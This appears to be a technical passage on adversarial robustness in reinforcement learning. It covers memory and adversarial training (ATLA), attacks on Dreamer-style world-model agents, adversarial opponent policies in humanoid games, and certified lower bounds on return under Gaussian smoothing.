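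Memory can also protect an agent. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* describes a grid world where false reports of a neighbouring cell defeat an agent without memory. The researchers held the adversary fixed and computed a policy that remembers past observations and actions. A controller with only eight memory states earned close to the full reward, though a new adversary trained against it might do better than the fixed one.

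ATLA, from the same paper, deals with this by alternately training the agent and the adversary. The researchers compared agents with and without an LSTM, a type of network with memory. The table shows the lowest return under six types of attack for the agent with median robustness among 21 training runs.

| Task | LSTM, standard training | ATLA, no memory | ATLA, LSTM | ATLA, LSTM and smoothness penalty |
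|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 784 | 976 | 1,224 | 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 1,259 | 2,213 | 3,219 | 3,239 |
| Ant | −513 | 33 | 716 | 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah | −886 | 2,170 | 2,485 | 4,806 |

Memory alone did not make agents robust, but it helped on all four tasks when the agents trained against an adversary. Adding a smoothness penalty then helped a lot on Ant and HalfCheetah but hardly at all on Walker2d. The paper's explanation is that an agent can fail for two reasons. Its network may respond erratically to tiny changes in its input, which smoothing corrects, or its strategy may be unsafe when observations are ambiguous, as in the grid world.

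Smoothing alone does not seem enough to fix the second problem. When the researchers raised the weight of the SA-PPO penalty on Hopper, the return under attack never reached that of the ATLA agents. At the highest weight, even the return without an attack was only 1,436.

World-model agents such as Dreamer keep an internal estimate of the current situation, predict how it will develop, and update it with each new image. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested four such agents on 20 tasks with five attacks, each aimed at a different part of the agent. For each pair of agent and task, they recorded which attack left the lowest performance, averaged over a range of attack budgets.

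| What the attack tries to do | Most harmful in |
|---|---|
| Lower the critic's estimate of future reward | 32 of 80 cases |
| Make the choice of action more random | 28 |
| Change the action distribution as much as possible | 12 |
| Move the internal estimate away from its true value | 4 |
| Make the new image contradict the agent's prediction | 4 |

The attack on the action distribution, the closest of the attacks to a per-step sensitivity measure, was the most harmful in only 15% of cases. The attack on the critic was surprisingly successful, since the SA-MDP paper objects that a low state value doesn't necessarily mean a bad action. In Dreamer agents, the critic and the network that picks actions read the same internal state, so corrupting that state for one probably corrupts it for the other.

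Perturbing the first half of an episode generally did more damage than perturbing the second half. Early errors can persist in the agent's memory, and they also have more time to do harm, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. Perturbing every second frame caused substantial damage, but perturbing every fourth or sixth frame had an effect close to that of random noise. The agents apparently recovered when they received enough correct images in between. But a fixed schedule may understate the danger. Lin and colleagues did as much damage to Atari agents with a quarter of the perturbations by choosing when to apply them.

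R2-Dreamer, the most robust of the four agents, trains with an extra term that discourages its internal features from duplicating one another. Zhang, Tan and colleagues suggest that this term improves the Jacobians through which a perturbation passes from image to memory to action. They did not measure those Jacobians, so their ranking can't be used to tell whether the less sensitive agents were more robust.

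### Opponents that behave oddly

In a two-player game, an attacker does not have to alter the observations. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave et al., 2019) trained opponents to defeat fixed agents in contests between simulated humanoids. In one contest, a runner has to get past a blocker. The trained blocker collapsed into a strange posture on the ground instead of blocking, and the runner often fell over anyway.

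The runner's observations were accurate, since the opponent really was lying there. But the opponent's posture was far from anything the runner had met in training, so the observations differed from normal ones by more than a small perturbation budget allows. A policy can have a low local Lipschitz constant in every state it usually visits and still respond badly to a posture it has never seen. Certificates for small changes in pixels or sensor readings don't cover this case.

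Gleave and colleagues also tested a runner that could not see its opponent, because they had replaced the opponent's position with a fixed value. This runner did much better against the strange opponent and worse against a normal one. Removing the runner's sensitivity to its opponent's position therefore blocked the attack, but it also removed information that the runner needed in ordinary play.

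### Certifying the return instead of the actions

A certificate for actions can't use the fact that many wrong actions are harmless, but a certificate for the return can. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, from September 2026, computes a return certificate in three steps:

1. The agent adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each observation before acting.
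2. If the attack shifts the centre of this noise by an $\ell_2$ length of at most $\epsilon$, the total variation distance between the noisy observations with and without the attack is at most $2\Phi(\epsilon/2\sigma)-1$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. The same limit then applies to the distribution of whole episodes.
3. The method finds the worst expected outcome over all distributions of episodes within that limit. It estimates this from sampled episodes and subtracts a margin for sampling error.

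For a return scaled between 0 and 1, the expected loss can't exceed the total variation distance. With $\sigma=0.05$, as in the paper's LunarLander test, the loss is at most 8% of the range for a budget of 0.01 and 38% for a budget of 0.05. Unlike the bounds that add up output changes step by step, this one has no factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ and doesn't require the network's Lipschitz constant.

Here, however, $\epsilon$ limits the combined perturbation over the whole episode, whereas in an SA-MDP the adversary may use the full budget on every observation. A perturbation of length 0.01 at each of 400 steps has a combined $\ell_2$ length of 0.2. The limit on the loss is then 95% of the range, which guarantees almost nothing.

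The derivation also assumes that the adversary alters only the first observation. To justify this, the paper cites Kumar and colleagues (2021), who showed that, for this kind of noise, the worst case reduces to an adversary that uses its entire budget at the first step.

The researchers then asked which training methods lead to better certificates. They trained agents to be risk-averse, meaning that the agents preferred a steady return to a variable one with the same average. Moderate risk aversion usually raised the certified return, particularly for large budgets, but too much lowered it again.

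Their simplest task shows how this can happen. A machine gradually wears out, and the agent decides at each step whether to repair it. A repair costs 2, or 5 if the machine has reached its worst condition. The best policy repairs the machine once its wear passes a threshold, and a risk-averse agent sets the threshold lower. Both agents switch abruptly from waiting to repairing, so neither policy is smoother. But the risk-averse agent switches while the machine is still in fairly good condition, when a misread sensor causes an early repair or a short delay but seldom a breakdown.
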